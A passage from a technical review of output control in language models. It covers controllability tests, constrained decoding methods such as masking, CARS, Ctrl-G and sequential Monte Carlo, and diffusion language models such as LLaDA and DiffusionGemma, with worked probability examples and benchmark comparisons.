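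On string length, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B usually produced the requested number of characters. Average word length was harder to control, and Qwen3-4B often defaulted to stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The word-length test has two weaknesses. Four of its five examples average between 3 and 4 letters per word, and the fifth, "Stop redistribution!", is labelled 10 but averages 9. The tolerance of 0.1 letters divides the range into 80 bins. If the requests are spread evenly, even a model that always met the request would land in each bin only 1.25 percent of the time. That is below the 5 percent threshold, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the bins a model misses.

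Larger Qwen3 models did better on both length tasks, with performance on word length improving suddenly at 4 billion parameters. Replacing greedy decoding with random sampling made the outputs more varied and less faithful to the requests, but did not change the overall pattern.

### Reachable outputs and reliable control

A model can have full coverage but poorly calibrated control, because a value counts as covered even if it appeared only after requests for a different one. For example, a model that wrote formally when asked for informal text, and informally when asked for formal text, could have perfect coverage. Cheng and colleagues found that the image generators FLUX-s and SDXL produced images at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. GenCtrl therefore measures calibration separately. A user who needs a strict format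 may do better with constrained decoding, which can rule out invalid tokens during generation.

The guarantees also depend on which requests, openings and measurements the experimenter chose, and a different set requires a new test, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The formality result for Qwen3-4B, for example, does not apply to a customer who opens with an angry complaint or words the request differently. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that such a certificate holds independently of any particular distribution of prompts, but this is true only of the formula for the number of samples, which is the same for every distribution. The same procedure could test other means of control, such as steering by changing activations, but these experiments used prompts.

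Testing several properties together quickly increases the number of dialogues needed. Ten bins for each of three unrelated properties make 1,000 combinations. If the requests are spread evenly over them, p can be no higher than 0.001, and testing a single opening takes about 9,900 dialogues. Cheng and colleagues suggest using coarser categories, such as safe and unsafe.

The results also provide little evidence about the strongest models, because the tests left out the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5, as The Decoder's news article *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* notes. On the length tasks, both coverage and accuracy improved with model size, so larger models may do much better. On formality, accuracy had mostly levelled off, so there is less reason to expect larger models to improve. A deployed model can also reason before it answers or run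 a program to count characters, and these tests did not measure how much that would help.

### Image generators

Cheng and colleagues gave image generators a single request, with no examples. FLUX-s was the best at producing a requested number of objects. The number it produced had a correlation above 0.9 with the number requested, but its median error was about 3.5 objects for requests of 0 to 20. The generators tended to put the object in the centre of the image even when the request specified a corner.

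FLUX-s and SDXL refine a whole image over several passes instead of generating it from left to right. Their failures show that a model can be hard to control without being autoregressive, so poor control in a language model is not by itself evidence against left-to-right generation. The comparison does not rule out left-to-right generation as a cause either, because the image generators had different training data and tasks, got no examples, and had their outputs counted by an object detector that can make mistakes. The differences between the three language models are also hard to attribute to generation order, since all three write from left to right but cover from 7 to 61 percent of the range on average word length.

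## Enforcing constraints while the text is generated

The software that runs a language model has the probability of every possible next token and can change these probabilities before it picks one. Constrained decoding uses this access to make the finished text meet a condition, such as a length of forty words, that a prompt alone cannot enforce.

Left-to-right generation makes it difficult to enforce a condition on the whole text, because the software has to choose each token before the later ones exist. If a sentence must end with "in the park", even the first word matters, since only some openings lead naturally to that ending.

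### Conditioning on the finished text

Let C be the condition that the finished text must meet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token, given the text so far and given that C will hold at the end, is

P(xₜ | past, C) = P(xₜ | past) · P(C | past, xₜ) / P(C | past)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so

P(xₜ | past, C) ∝ P(xₜ | past) · P(C | past, xₜ)

The model supplies the first factor at every step. The second is the probability that the model would satisfy C if it chose token xₜ and then continued freely. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this the survival probability, and work on grammars, such as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), calls it expected future grammaticality. Software that could compute it exactly could generate from left to right and produce only valid texts, in the same relative proportions as the unconstrained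 model.

Suppose token A has probability 0.9, but only 1 percent of the model's continuations of it are valid. Token B has probability 0.1, and 90 percent of its continuations are valid. The probability of choosing A and ending with a valid text is 0.009, compared with 0.09 for B, so the correct probability of A is 0.009/0.099, or about 9 percent. A method that only checks whether a valid continuation exists keeps both tokens and picks A 90 percent of the time.

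The second factor is a sum over every possible continuation, so computing it can be as hard as solving the logic puzzles of Lin and colleagues. Practical methods either estimate the sum or handle only conditions for which it is manageable.

### Masking invalid tokens

The most common method replaces the second factor with 1 if any valid continuation exists and 0 if none does. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that leaves no valid continuation and rescales the rest.

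A finite automaton can keep track of simple conditions. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) give an automaton for texts that must contain "gets cold". It has three states: the phrase has not begun, the last word was "gets", and the phrase is complete. Each new word determines the next state, and the automaton accepts a text that ends in the third state. An automaton can also count up to forty words, or combine several such conditions. Nested structures of unlimited depth, such as brackets within brackets, require a context-free grammar, which engineers usually use to define programming languages and data formats.

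A model's tokens rarely line up with a grammar's symbols. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has written "bv" in a language for operations on bits. The operator could still become "bvand", "bvor" or "bvlshr", so the software has to keep all three open. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that existing tools needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars for this. Their own algorithm was about 18 times faster. They also found faults in several optimised decoders, some of which let invalid texts through while others blocked valid tokens. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) has since given the first computer-checked proof that such a decoder is correct from end to end.

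A correct mask removes every token that cannot lead to a valid text. For this one class of errors, e in LeCun's formula is therefore zero at each step, and (1 − e)ⁿ stays at 1 however long the text grows. The same automata can also constrain diffusion language models, as *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows.

Even if every token is permitted, the output can be useless because the text never finishes. A model writing JSON, a data format built from nested braces, can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 requests to call a software function, with a limit of 128 tokens. Even when combined with a method that compares several drafts, ordinary masking produced valid JSON only about 95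 percent of the time. A stricter mask, which also checks whether the text can still finish within the limit, raised this to 100 percent with almost no overhead.

Neither mask corrects the proportions. Özgü and colleagues illustrate the distortion with a toy model that writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. Each should therefore have probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because a first digit of 0 leaves no other valid ending. The distortion can also make ordinary prose incoherent. When Zhang and colleagues used a masking tool to require the ending "in the park", it attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment about a "silhouette". Their own method produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

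### Whether masking makes answers worse

Earlier studies found that models solved problems less well when they had to answer in a strict format, and many blamed masking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, dispute this. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, then masking changes the probability of a valid answer Y to

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

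Each Z is at most 1, so the mask never makes a valid answer less likely. This proof applies when the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and the constraint permits the right answer.

They also tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4 percent when it reasoned inside a constrained JSON object, and 60.7 percent when it reasoned in ordinary prose and a second model extracted the answer. Restricting the extracted answer to exactly four letters raised the score to 66.1 percent. The reasoning format thus mattered more than the mask, although Qwen3-8B did best with JSON. Constraints on the reasoning itself were less dependable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 percent on a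 set of competition mathematics problems.

This result is compatible with the distortion. In the example with A and B, masking raises the share of outputs that are valid and begin with B from 9 to 10 percent, and the share that are valid and begin with A from 0.9 to 90 percent. Nearly all the gain in valid text therefore goes to outputs that begin with A, the wrong kind. A comparison with unconstrained output cannot reveal this, because outputs that break the format count as wrong. A stricter test compares masked outputs with the valid texts the model produces without masking.

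Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, using 1,034 questions from Spider, a benchmark for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.5 percent correctly with masking, and 57.6 percent when it wrote freely and the software discarded invalid queries until one was valid.

### Rejecting invalid texts and learning from them

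Rejection sampling generates text without constraints and discards the outputs that fail. It preserves the model's distribution exactly but needs 1/P(C) attempts on average, about ten in the example with A and B. In many structured formats, fewer than 1 percent of unconstrained attempts are valid.

Grammar-aligned decoding reduces this waste by storing the dead ends it has found. Its original algorithm, ASAp (2024), starts from masking and gradually lowers its estimate of the second factor wherever it has met invalid continuations. The outputs approach the correct distribution, but early ones can be badly skewed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp is also slow when many different errors are possible, because it has to discover each one separately.

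The algorithm of Parys and colleagues, CARS, is exact from the first sample. For every beginning u that the model has visited, it stores p(u), the probability that a free continuation avoids all the dead ends found so far. It then draws the next token a with probability

P(a | u) · p(ua) / p(u)

This has the same form as the correct formula, with p as an upper bound on the unknown factor. The bound starts at 1 and falls as the algorithm finds more dead ends. CARS accepts a finished text only if it is valid, so a loose bound slows sampling but does not distort the result.

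CARS also uses each attempt to rule out many invalid texts. Suppose valid texts are sums such as 1+0+1, and the model writes "0++". A simpler method would rule out only texts that begin with "0++". CARS checks every position, so it also rules out texts that begin with "+" or "01". In Parys and colleagues' illustration, the simpler method eliminates 9 percent of the total probability and CARS eliminates more than 60 percent.

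On Spider, CARS matched the accuracy of rejection sampling with 1.11 attempts per query instead of 2.06. To produce 100 valid molecules of a given chemical class, it needed 183 attempts on average, compared with 793 for rejection sampling. Preserving the distribution also helped with software testing. An automatic testing tool ran about 7,985 lines of an XML parser's code when given test files produced by CARS, compared with 7,115 when given files produced by masking.

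The algorithm works poorly when errors appear late in outputs that begin differently. If the twentieth token must be a particular word, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of nineteen-token openings. With one SQL test format, no exact method obtained 100 valid files from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts.

### Learned predictors of the future

Another approach, introduced by FUDGE in 2021, is to train a small classifier to estimate the second factor directly. The classifier predicts from an unfinished text how likely the finished text is to have the desired property, and each token's probability is multiplied by that estimate. This works for any property with labelled examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will have the property. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CommonGen, where a sentence must include three to five given concepts, FUDGE included all of them only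 47 percent of the time.

Özgü and colleagues combine a predictor with a mask, which still guarantees valid output. For each grammar, their tool, SHIM, has the model write 1,000 texts without constraints and labels each one as valid or invalid. A simple statistical model then learns to predict the label from the candidate token and the grammar checker's state. On 12 of 14 grammars for bit operations, SHIM's output was closer to the correct distribution than the output of masking alone. SHIM also took slightly less time per text, probably because it avoided long, forced endings. Results on SQL were mixed and covered only four queries. The experiments did not test whether the answers were right.

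*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model instead of correcting its probabilities. It generates candidates under a mask and uses reinforcement learning to reward good complete texts, so the model can learn to avoid valid tokens that lead to poor endings.

### A companion model that can look ahead

A transformer cannot efficiently add up the probabilities of all valid endings, but some simpler models can. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced GeLaTo, which estimates the second factor with a hidden Markov model (HMM) trained to imitate the language model. An HMM describes text as a chain of hidden states, each of which determines the probabilities of the token it produces and of the next state. Given the current state, the rest of the text does not depend on anything earlier, so the sum over endings can be computed efficiently.

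GeLaTo handled only required keywords. Its successor Ctrl-G, by Zhang and colleagues, accepts any condition that a finite automaton can express. Write F(t, z, s) for the probability that the text will be valid after n tokens, if the HMM is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample a large number of texts from the language model and fit an HMM to them. This happens only once, whatever constraints users later choose.
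2. Express the condition as an automaton.
3. At the last position, set F(n, z, s) to 1 if s is an accepting state and to 0 otherwise.
4. Work backwards with F(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(x | z′) · F(t+1, z′, s′). The sum runs over all next hidden states z′ and tokens x, and s′ is the automaton's state after it reads x.
5. Generate from left to right. For each candidate token, average F over the hidden states, weighted by how well they explain the text so far. Multiply the result by the language model's probability, draw a token and update both states.

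Suppose three tokens remain, the text must still include "gets cold", and an HMM with a single hidden state always gives "gets" a probability of 0.1 and "cold" 0.05. If the next token is "gets", "cold" can follow immediately or after a second "gets", so the HMM's probability of meeting the constraint is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.055. After any other token, the last two must be "gets" and "cold", which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the language model gave "gets" a probability of 0.2, weighting its predictions by these probabilities raises that to 0.011/(0.011 + 0.004), or 73 percent.

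F is zero wherever no valid ending exists, so the finished text always meets the condition. The proportions are only as accurate as the HMM's estimates, but the language model still supplies the wording. The computation needed to generate a text grows in proportion to its length, the number of connections in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states in the HMM.

On CommonGen, Ctrl-G included all the required concepts in every sentence and matched reference sentences more closely than earlier methods on most measures. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on story writing, using the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and an HMM with about 2 billion parameters. In the 800 tasks, Ctrl-G had to continue a story or write a passage for the middle of one, often with required phrases, a word limit or both. Human raters judged the quality of the text without knowing the constraints.

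| | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that met the constraints | 57% | 100% |
| Quality of continuations (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Insertions that met the constraints | 36% | 100% |
| Quality of insertions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.67 |

Inserting a passage is difficult for a model that writes from left to right because the passage has to lead into text that already exists. Ctrl-G treats the following text as part of the constraint. The language model reads only what comes before the gap, and the HMM steers it towards what comes after. The comparison with GPT-4, a 2023 model, was somewhat unfair because the experimenters picked GPT-4's most probable output from 128 samples for each task without first discarding those that broke the constraints, which a simple program could have done.

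*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) explores an extension in which the HMM also adapts to the text so far. A more basic limitation is that finite automata cannot represent unlimited nesting. Prompting does not solve this. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) asked four large open models for a short, correctly nested sequence of square and angle brackets. All four failed consistently, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro.

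Scribner and colleagues extend Ctrl-G to grammars of the kind that defines most programming languages. Their method, PASTA-G, keeps a stack of the structures that are still open. To close everything within k tokens, the model must first close the top item v in some number u of tokens and then the rest, W, in the remaining k − u. In the simplest case,

P(vW closes in k) = Σᵤ P(v closes in u) · P(W closes in k − u)

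If the HMM produces opening and closing brackets with equal probability, one open bracket closes after exactly one token with probability 0.5 and after exactly three with probability 0.125. Two open brackets close after exactly four tokens if one takes one token and the other takes three, in either order, so the probability is 2 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.125. Because the method can reuse the probabilities for single stack items, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the text's length. Ctrl-G would need a separate automaton state for every possible stack, and the number of stacks grows exponentially.

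PASTA-G's probabilities matched those from a full enumeration on bracket sequences of up to ten tokens. Scribner and colleagues have not yet applied it to a real programming language, which would require them to handle the mismatch between the model's tokens and the grammar's symbols.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts in parallel and shifts computation to the ones that are going well, without needing a formula for the text still to come. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it to control language models. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed it for code and other formal languages.

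The algorithm starts with N empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1. It then repeats three steps until all of them are finished:

1. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from the masked distribution.
2. Update its weight with w ← w · Z · φ(new text) / φ(old text). Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling, and φ is an optional score from a slower check, such as running the unfinished program.
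3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw N new ones from the old in proportion to their weights, and give them equal weights. Promising texts are copied several times, and poor ones disappear.

In the example of A and B, about nine of ten particles begin with A and one with B. Suppose the permitted next tokens have a total probability of only 0.01 after A, compared with 0.9 after B. The B particle then holds 0.9/(0.9 + 9 × 0.01) of the weight, or 91 percent, which is the correct share. After the redraw, about nine of the ten particles begin with B.

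The method can only choose among texts it has started. If each particle has a 10 percent chance of beginning with B, the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, with ten particles and about 0.5 percent with fifty. If the problem with A appeared only a hundred tokens later, the weights would not reflect it until then, and earlier resampling might already have removed every particle that began with B.

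Loula and colleagues tested ten particles on four tasks, with Llama models of 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for data science.

| Task | Slower check | Model alone | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a block-stacking plan (accuracy) | simulate the plan | 6.3% | 41.9% |
| Write data science programs (accuracy) | run the code on a test case | 21.3% | 40.7% |
| Write SQL queries (accuracy) | match columns to tables | 53.1% | 62.0% |
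| Design drug-like molecules (score from 0 to 1) | check the partial structure | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Much of the improvement came from the slower checks, which supply information that the model lacks on its own. Correcting the bias of masking brought smaller gains. Loula and colleagues suggest that this bias may matter less for code-like languages than for ordinary prose. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also has to generate ten texts instead of one.

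Better predictions of later tokens reduce the number of particles needed. Dang and colleagues therefore used an automaton and an HMM, as in Ctrl-G, to propose each particle's next token. On Spider, this method scored 56.2 percent with one particle, below the 59.8 percent for ordinary masking. With eight particles, it scored 69.1 percent, compared with 67.2 percent.

The table below compares the main methods. Dang and colleagues measured the slowdowns for masking and for the HMM on function calls, and Özgü and colleagues measured the time for ASAp. Most of the other figures come from different models and tasks, so they give only the rough scale of each method's overhead.

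| Method | Finished text always valid? | Preserves the model's proportions? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | yes, if it finishes in time | no | 1.08 times the normal time per token |
| Masking with a length limit | yes | no | 1.10 times |
| CARS | yes, but it may not find one | exactly | 1.11 attempts per SQL query |
| ASAp | yes, if it finishes in time | after many samples | up to 84 minutes for one SQL query |
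| FUDGE | no | approximately | a new classifier for each kind of condition |
| SHIM | yes, if it finishes in time | approximately | up to 1.25 times the time of masking |
| Automaton with HMM | yes | approximately | 3.1 to 10.2 times the normal time per token |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with masking | yes, if it finishes in time | with enough particles | one text per particle, plus any slower checks |

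### Conditions that no program can check

All the guarantees depend on a program that can decide whether a text meets the condition. A program can check that a date is in the right format, but not that a historical claim is true or that a refusal is tactful. In Dang and colleagues' function-calling test, the strongest method with sixteen particles produced valid JSON every time, but only 71.6 percent of its calls had the right function and arguments.

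A checkable rule can sometimes serve as a proxy for what people want. Zhang and colleagues tested one on 293 school mathematics problems where Tulu 2 had failed to use all the numbers in the question. Requiring the model's reasoning to mention every number raised its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3 percent. Most answers were still wrong because mentioning a number is much easier than using it correctly.

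To control style, safety or persona, *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) replaces the automaton with a classifier and uses an HMM to estimate how the finished text will score. Sequential Monte Carlo can likewise use another language model's rating of a draft. A company could use either method to make its replies more tactful, but the classifier's or second model's ability to detect tact would limit the improvement.

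## Comparison with diffusion language models

If language models are hard to control because they write from left to right, models that write in another way should be easier to control. Researchers can test this with diffusion language models, because these can still change the beginning of a passage while they generate its end.

### Masked diffusion on a six-token reply

Suppose a training text is the reply "Your flight leaves at noon.", which has six tokens including the full stop. The software draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. With t = 0.5, the result might be

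Your _ leaves _ _ .

The network is usually a transformer without the causal mask, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. At every hidden position it assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The standard loss is

(1/t) · Σ −ln P(true token | visible text), summed over the hidden positions

If the model gives "flight" a probability of 0.5, "at" 0.8 and "noon" 0.4, the loss is (0.693 + 0.223 + 0.916) / 0.5, or about 3.7.

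To write a reply, the model starts with six hidden positions and repeats three steps:

1. Predict a distribution at every hidden position.
2. Draw a token for each of them.
3. Keep the tokens it is most certain of and hide the others again.

LLaDA and Dream, two open models from 2025, measure certainty differently. LLaDA keeps the tokens with the highest probability, and Dream keeps those at the positions with the lowest entropy. Three passes might produce

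Your _ _ _ _ .
Your flight leaves _ _ .
Your flight leaves at noon .

This takes half as many passes as writing one token at a time, but the last pass can combine words that don't belong together. If "at noon" and "on Tuesday" are equally good endings, the model gives each of these four words a probability of 0.5 in its position. Like the separate heads in multi-token prediction, it chooses the two tokens independently, so half of its replies end in "at Tuesday" or "on noon". Filling one position per pass avoids the problem, because "noon" becomes nearly certain once "at" is in place, but it brings the total back to six passes.

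### Continuous diffusion and gradient guidance

A continuous diffusion model works on embeddings instead of tokens. It starts with random numbers at every position, removes the noise gradually and converts the vectors to tokens at the end. Because vectors can change by small amounts, a developer can use a gradient to push the whole text towards a condition C. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, write one step as

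xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + γσₜ² ∇ ln P(C | xₜ) + σₜε

Here μ(xₜ) is the model's estimate of a slightly cleaner text, and ε is fresh noise, scaled by σₜ. The middle term points in the direction that most increases the probability of meeting the condition, and γ scales this term. P(C | xₜ) has the same role as the probability of a valid ending in constrained decoding, but its gradient adjusts all positions together.

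Diffusion-LM introduced this kind of control for text, including control over syntax, in 2022. Its weak point was converting vectors back to tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the vectors can drift into regions that correspond to no token, and rounding them to the nearest token then produces incoherent text.

### From LLaDA to the newest models

Diffusion models that work directly on tokens then became dominant. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch, while Dream, with 7 billion, started from the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, according to *DiffRetriever* (2026).

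In another test, models were given a line from a famous Chinese poem and had to supply either the next line or the previous one. LLaDA did about equally well in both directions. It beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line, but GPT-4o was far better at supplying the next. This fits the explanation that the reversal curse comes from a training objective that teaches models to predict in only one direction.

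The newest models are larger. LLaDA 2.1 Flash has 100 billion parameters, and DiffusionGemma has 25 billion, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining its autoregressive model Gemma 4. Continuous diffusion is also making a comeback, according to *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026). One example is Sigma, which has versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) reports that Sigma is competitive with token-based diffusion models in mathematics and coding.

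DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens instead of masks, and the model can replace any of them until the block is finished. In every pass it keeps the most certain tokens, up to a limit on their total uncertainty, and replaces the rest with new random ones. The limit reduces conflicts between tokens, such as "at Tuesday". After about twelve passes on average, the model makes the block permanent and starts the next. Its answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, average 6,445 tokens, or about 25 blocks. The model writes texts of that length from left to right, one block at a time, so LeCun's objection applies to its blocks.

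### How refining the whole text helps and hurts

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* illustrates the benefit with a prompt that asks for the answer to 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked out that the answer was −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but the model changed this to −15 and then to −25 as the reasoning below it took shape. This is a single chosen example, and both models had their separate reasoning mode switched off. Reasoning before the answer would remove the difficulty for Gemma 4, as it does for the first step of the path-star task.

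Filling several positions at once is a disadvantage when a condition links them. For example, if a two-character text must be a number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but a model that fills both positions at once may take the first character from ".1" and the second from "1.", which gives "..". Masking invalid tokens cannot prevent this, because a full stop is permitted in either position and only the combination is wrong. A left-to-right model chooses the second character after the first, so if the first is a full stop, the mask can exclude another.

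*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* solves this for conditions that an automaton can check. Within one pass, the model predicts each position independently, so the algorithm can add up the probabilities of all valid combinations exactly and then draw a whole combination instead of separate tokens. If the condition permits only "at noon" and "on Tuesday", each comes up half the time and they never mix. The calculation doesn't account for later passes, so valid texts may still appear in the wrong proportions.

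In a test of function calls in JSON format, the method raised Dream's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the model always took the most probable tokens, and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent when it drew tokens at random. The method took about 4 percent more time. On school mathematics problems, where the automaton checked only how the model wrote its expressions, accuracy rose only from 39.9 to 40.2 percent.

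Even with this help, the diffusion models did not outscore the autoregressive ones. When the calls had to be in Python format, Dream scored 69.7 percent and LLaDA 64.0 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 80.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. The models are similar in size but differ in training data. The autoregressive scores come from a public leaderboard, so prompts and decoding may differ too.

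### Regular expressions

Kim and colleagues built a tool called DIFFINITY that applies gradient guidance to regular expressions, which are text patterns that a finite automaton can check. The pattern c(a|u)t, for example, permits "cat" and "cut". Suppose the current vectors give "c" a probability of 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. The probability of a valid text is then

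0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28

The gradient of the logarithm of this probability determines how to move the vectors. DIFFINITY computes the probability directly from the automaton, so a new pattern requires no training. Classifiers trained to estimate the probability worked far worse and produced no valid JSON.

The experiments covered 180 patterns, with texts of 64 tokens. DIFFINITY steered PLAID, a continuous diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. The autoregressive baseline was GPT-2 Large with ordinary masking, and the third system combined LLaDA with an earlier automaton method. The table gives the percentage of texts that matched the pattern.

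| Patterns | DIFFINITY | GPT-2 Large | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 JSON formats | 68.4 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| 110 natural-language patterns | 92.9 | 20.5 | nearly 100 |

LLaDA scored high on natural language, but its text became incoherent. Its perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 23.9 without constraints to 222.8 with them. DIFFINITY left PLAID's perplexity almost unchanged.

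GPT-2 failed on natural language because it put off required words that were unlikely continuations. When the second word had to be "cat", it often kept adding letters to the first word until it ran out of tokens. Ctrl-G prevents this, as does a mask that checks whether the text can still finish within the token limit, but Kim and colleagues did not compare DIFFINITY with either. The 20.5 percent result therefore applies to one weak decoding method and is little evidence about left-to-right generation in general.

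The comparison was uneven in other ways too. PLAID has more parameters than GPT-2 Large, though it performed between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium in earlier tests. The two models had different training data. PLAID made 1,024 passes for each natural-language text, while GPT-2 needed at most one pass per token.

### Repairing a program while the model writes it

An automaton cannot check whether a program does what its user wants. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CDC, a method that uses the drafts of the whole program that a diffusion model produces along the way. A second model, trained on records of which programs passed their tests, estimates whether the current draft would pass and which tokens matter most to that estimate. CDC adjusts the diffusion model's predictions at those positions and can hide the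 tokens again so that the remaining passes rewrite them.

On 164 C++ programming problems, CDC raised the share that Dream-Coder 7B solved with one sample from 34.1 to 65.2 percent. Enforcing C++ grammar raised it only to 37.8 percent. CDC took 1.89 times as long as ordinary generation, but drawing two samples and choosing the better one, which takes a similar amount of time, added only about 3 percentage points.

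The advantage over autoregressive models is much less clear. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 59.8 percent of the problems, and 64.0 percent when allowed one retry after failing the tests, which is two problems fewer than CDC's 65.2 percent. The models are close in size but were trained on different data, and CDC's second model could intervene throughout generation, while DeepSeek-Coder got one retry. An autoregressive model could use a similar predictor to choose among unfinished drafts, as in sequential Monte Carlo, but the experiments did not include this.

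On a security benchmark, CDC used a scanner for known code vulnerabilities and raised the share of Dream-Coder's programs that were both correct and secure from 12.0 to 34.3 percent. DeepSeek-Coder remained ahead, rising from 21.3 to 39.8 percent with one retry. However, CDC edited a median of only 12 tokens per correction, compared with 113 for a retry, which is useful when a developer wants to keep the rest of the program unchanged.

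### Arranging shapes

*When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for sequential generation, although the task was arranging shapes, not writing prose. Given a description such as "perched bird", a model had to place the seven pieces of a tangram to form one connected figure without overlaps.

A diffusion model that set all positions together produced valid figures at most 4.3 percent of the time, even with strong guidance. An autoregressive model that placed one piece at a time reached 54 to 61 percent. Masking placements that caused an immediate overlap raised this to 86–88 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 99.3 percent.

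The diffusion model failed mainly because it worked with continuous coordinates. Two pieces touch only if their positions match almost exactly. If each of six contacts has a tolerance of 0.01, valid figures make up roughly 0.01⁶, or 10⁻¹², of all possible layouts. The autoregressive model chose from a finite set of placements next to pieces already on the board. The experiment changed both the representation and the order, so it cannot separate their effects. Language models that diffuse over tokens do not have to produce exact coordinates.

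A second task supports this reading. The models had to fit rectangles into a box without overlaps, but the rectangles did not have to touch. Diffusion succeeded in 55 to 57 percent of cases, and the autoregressive model with a mask in only 27 to 30 percent. The autoregressive model outperformed diffusion only after additional training with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate to as much as 62 percent. A tree search that considered later placements raised it to 74 percent.

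### One model in both orders

DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison because the same weights can generate text either by diffusion or from left to right, so size and training data match exactly. The table gives scores in percent with reasoning switched on. IFEval tests whether replies follow explicit instructions, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Tau2 Retail simulates customer service.

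| Test | Gemma 4 before conversion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |

Of these tests, IFEval comes closest to measuring control, and the order in which the model wrote made almost no difference to its scores. All the scores were near the maximum, though, so a harder test might reveal a gap. On the other tests, the model did better when it wrote from left to right, most clearly in mathematics.

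The comparison did not match decoding effort. On average, the model wrote about 5,200 tokens per answer from left to right and 4,000 with diffusion, where it generated about 20 tokens per pass. Its weights also came from an autoregressive model, and the last stage of training favoured speed as well as correct answers. A model trained for diffusion from the start and given more passes might do better.

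Runaway errors occur in diffusion models as well as in models that write one token at a time. Before that last stage of training, limiting the model to 48 passes per block often made it repeat tokens in a loop, and the finished model still occasionally does this.

### Training cost and quality

Training a diffusion model from scratch takes more computation than training an autoregressive one. An often-cited study put the difference at a factor of 16. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models on the same text to measure again how much more computation a diffusion model needs to predict held-out text as well as an autoregressive one.

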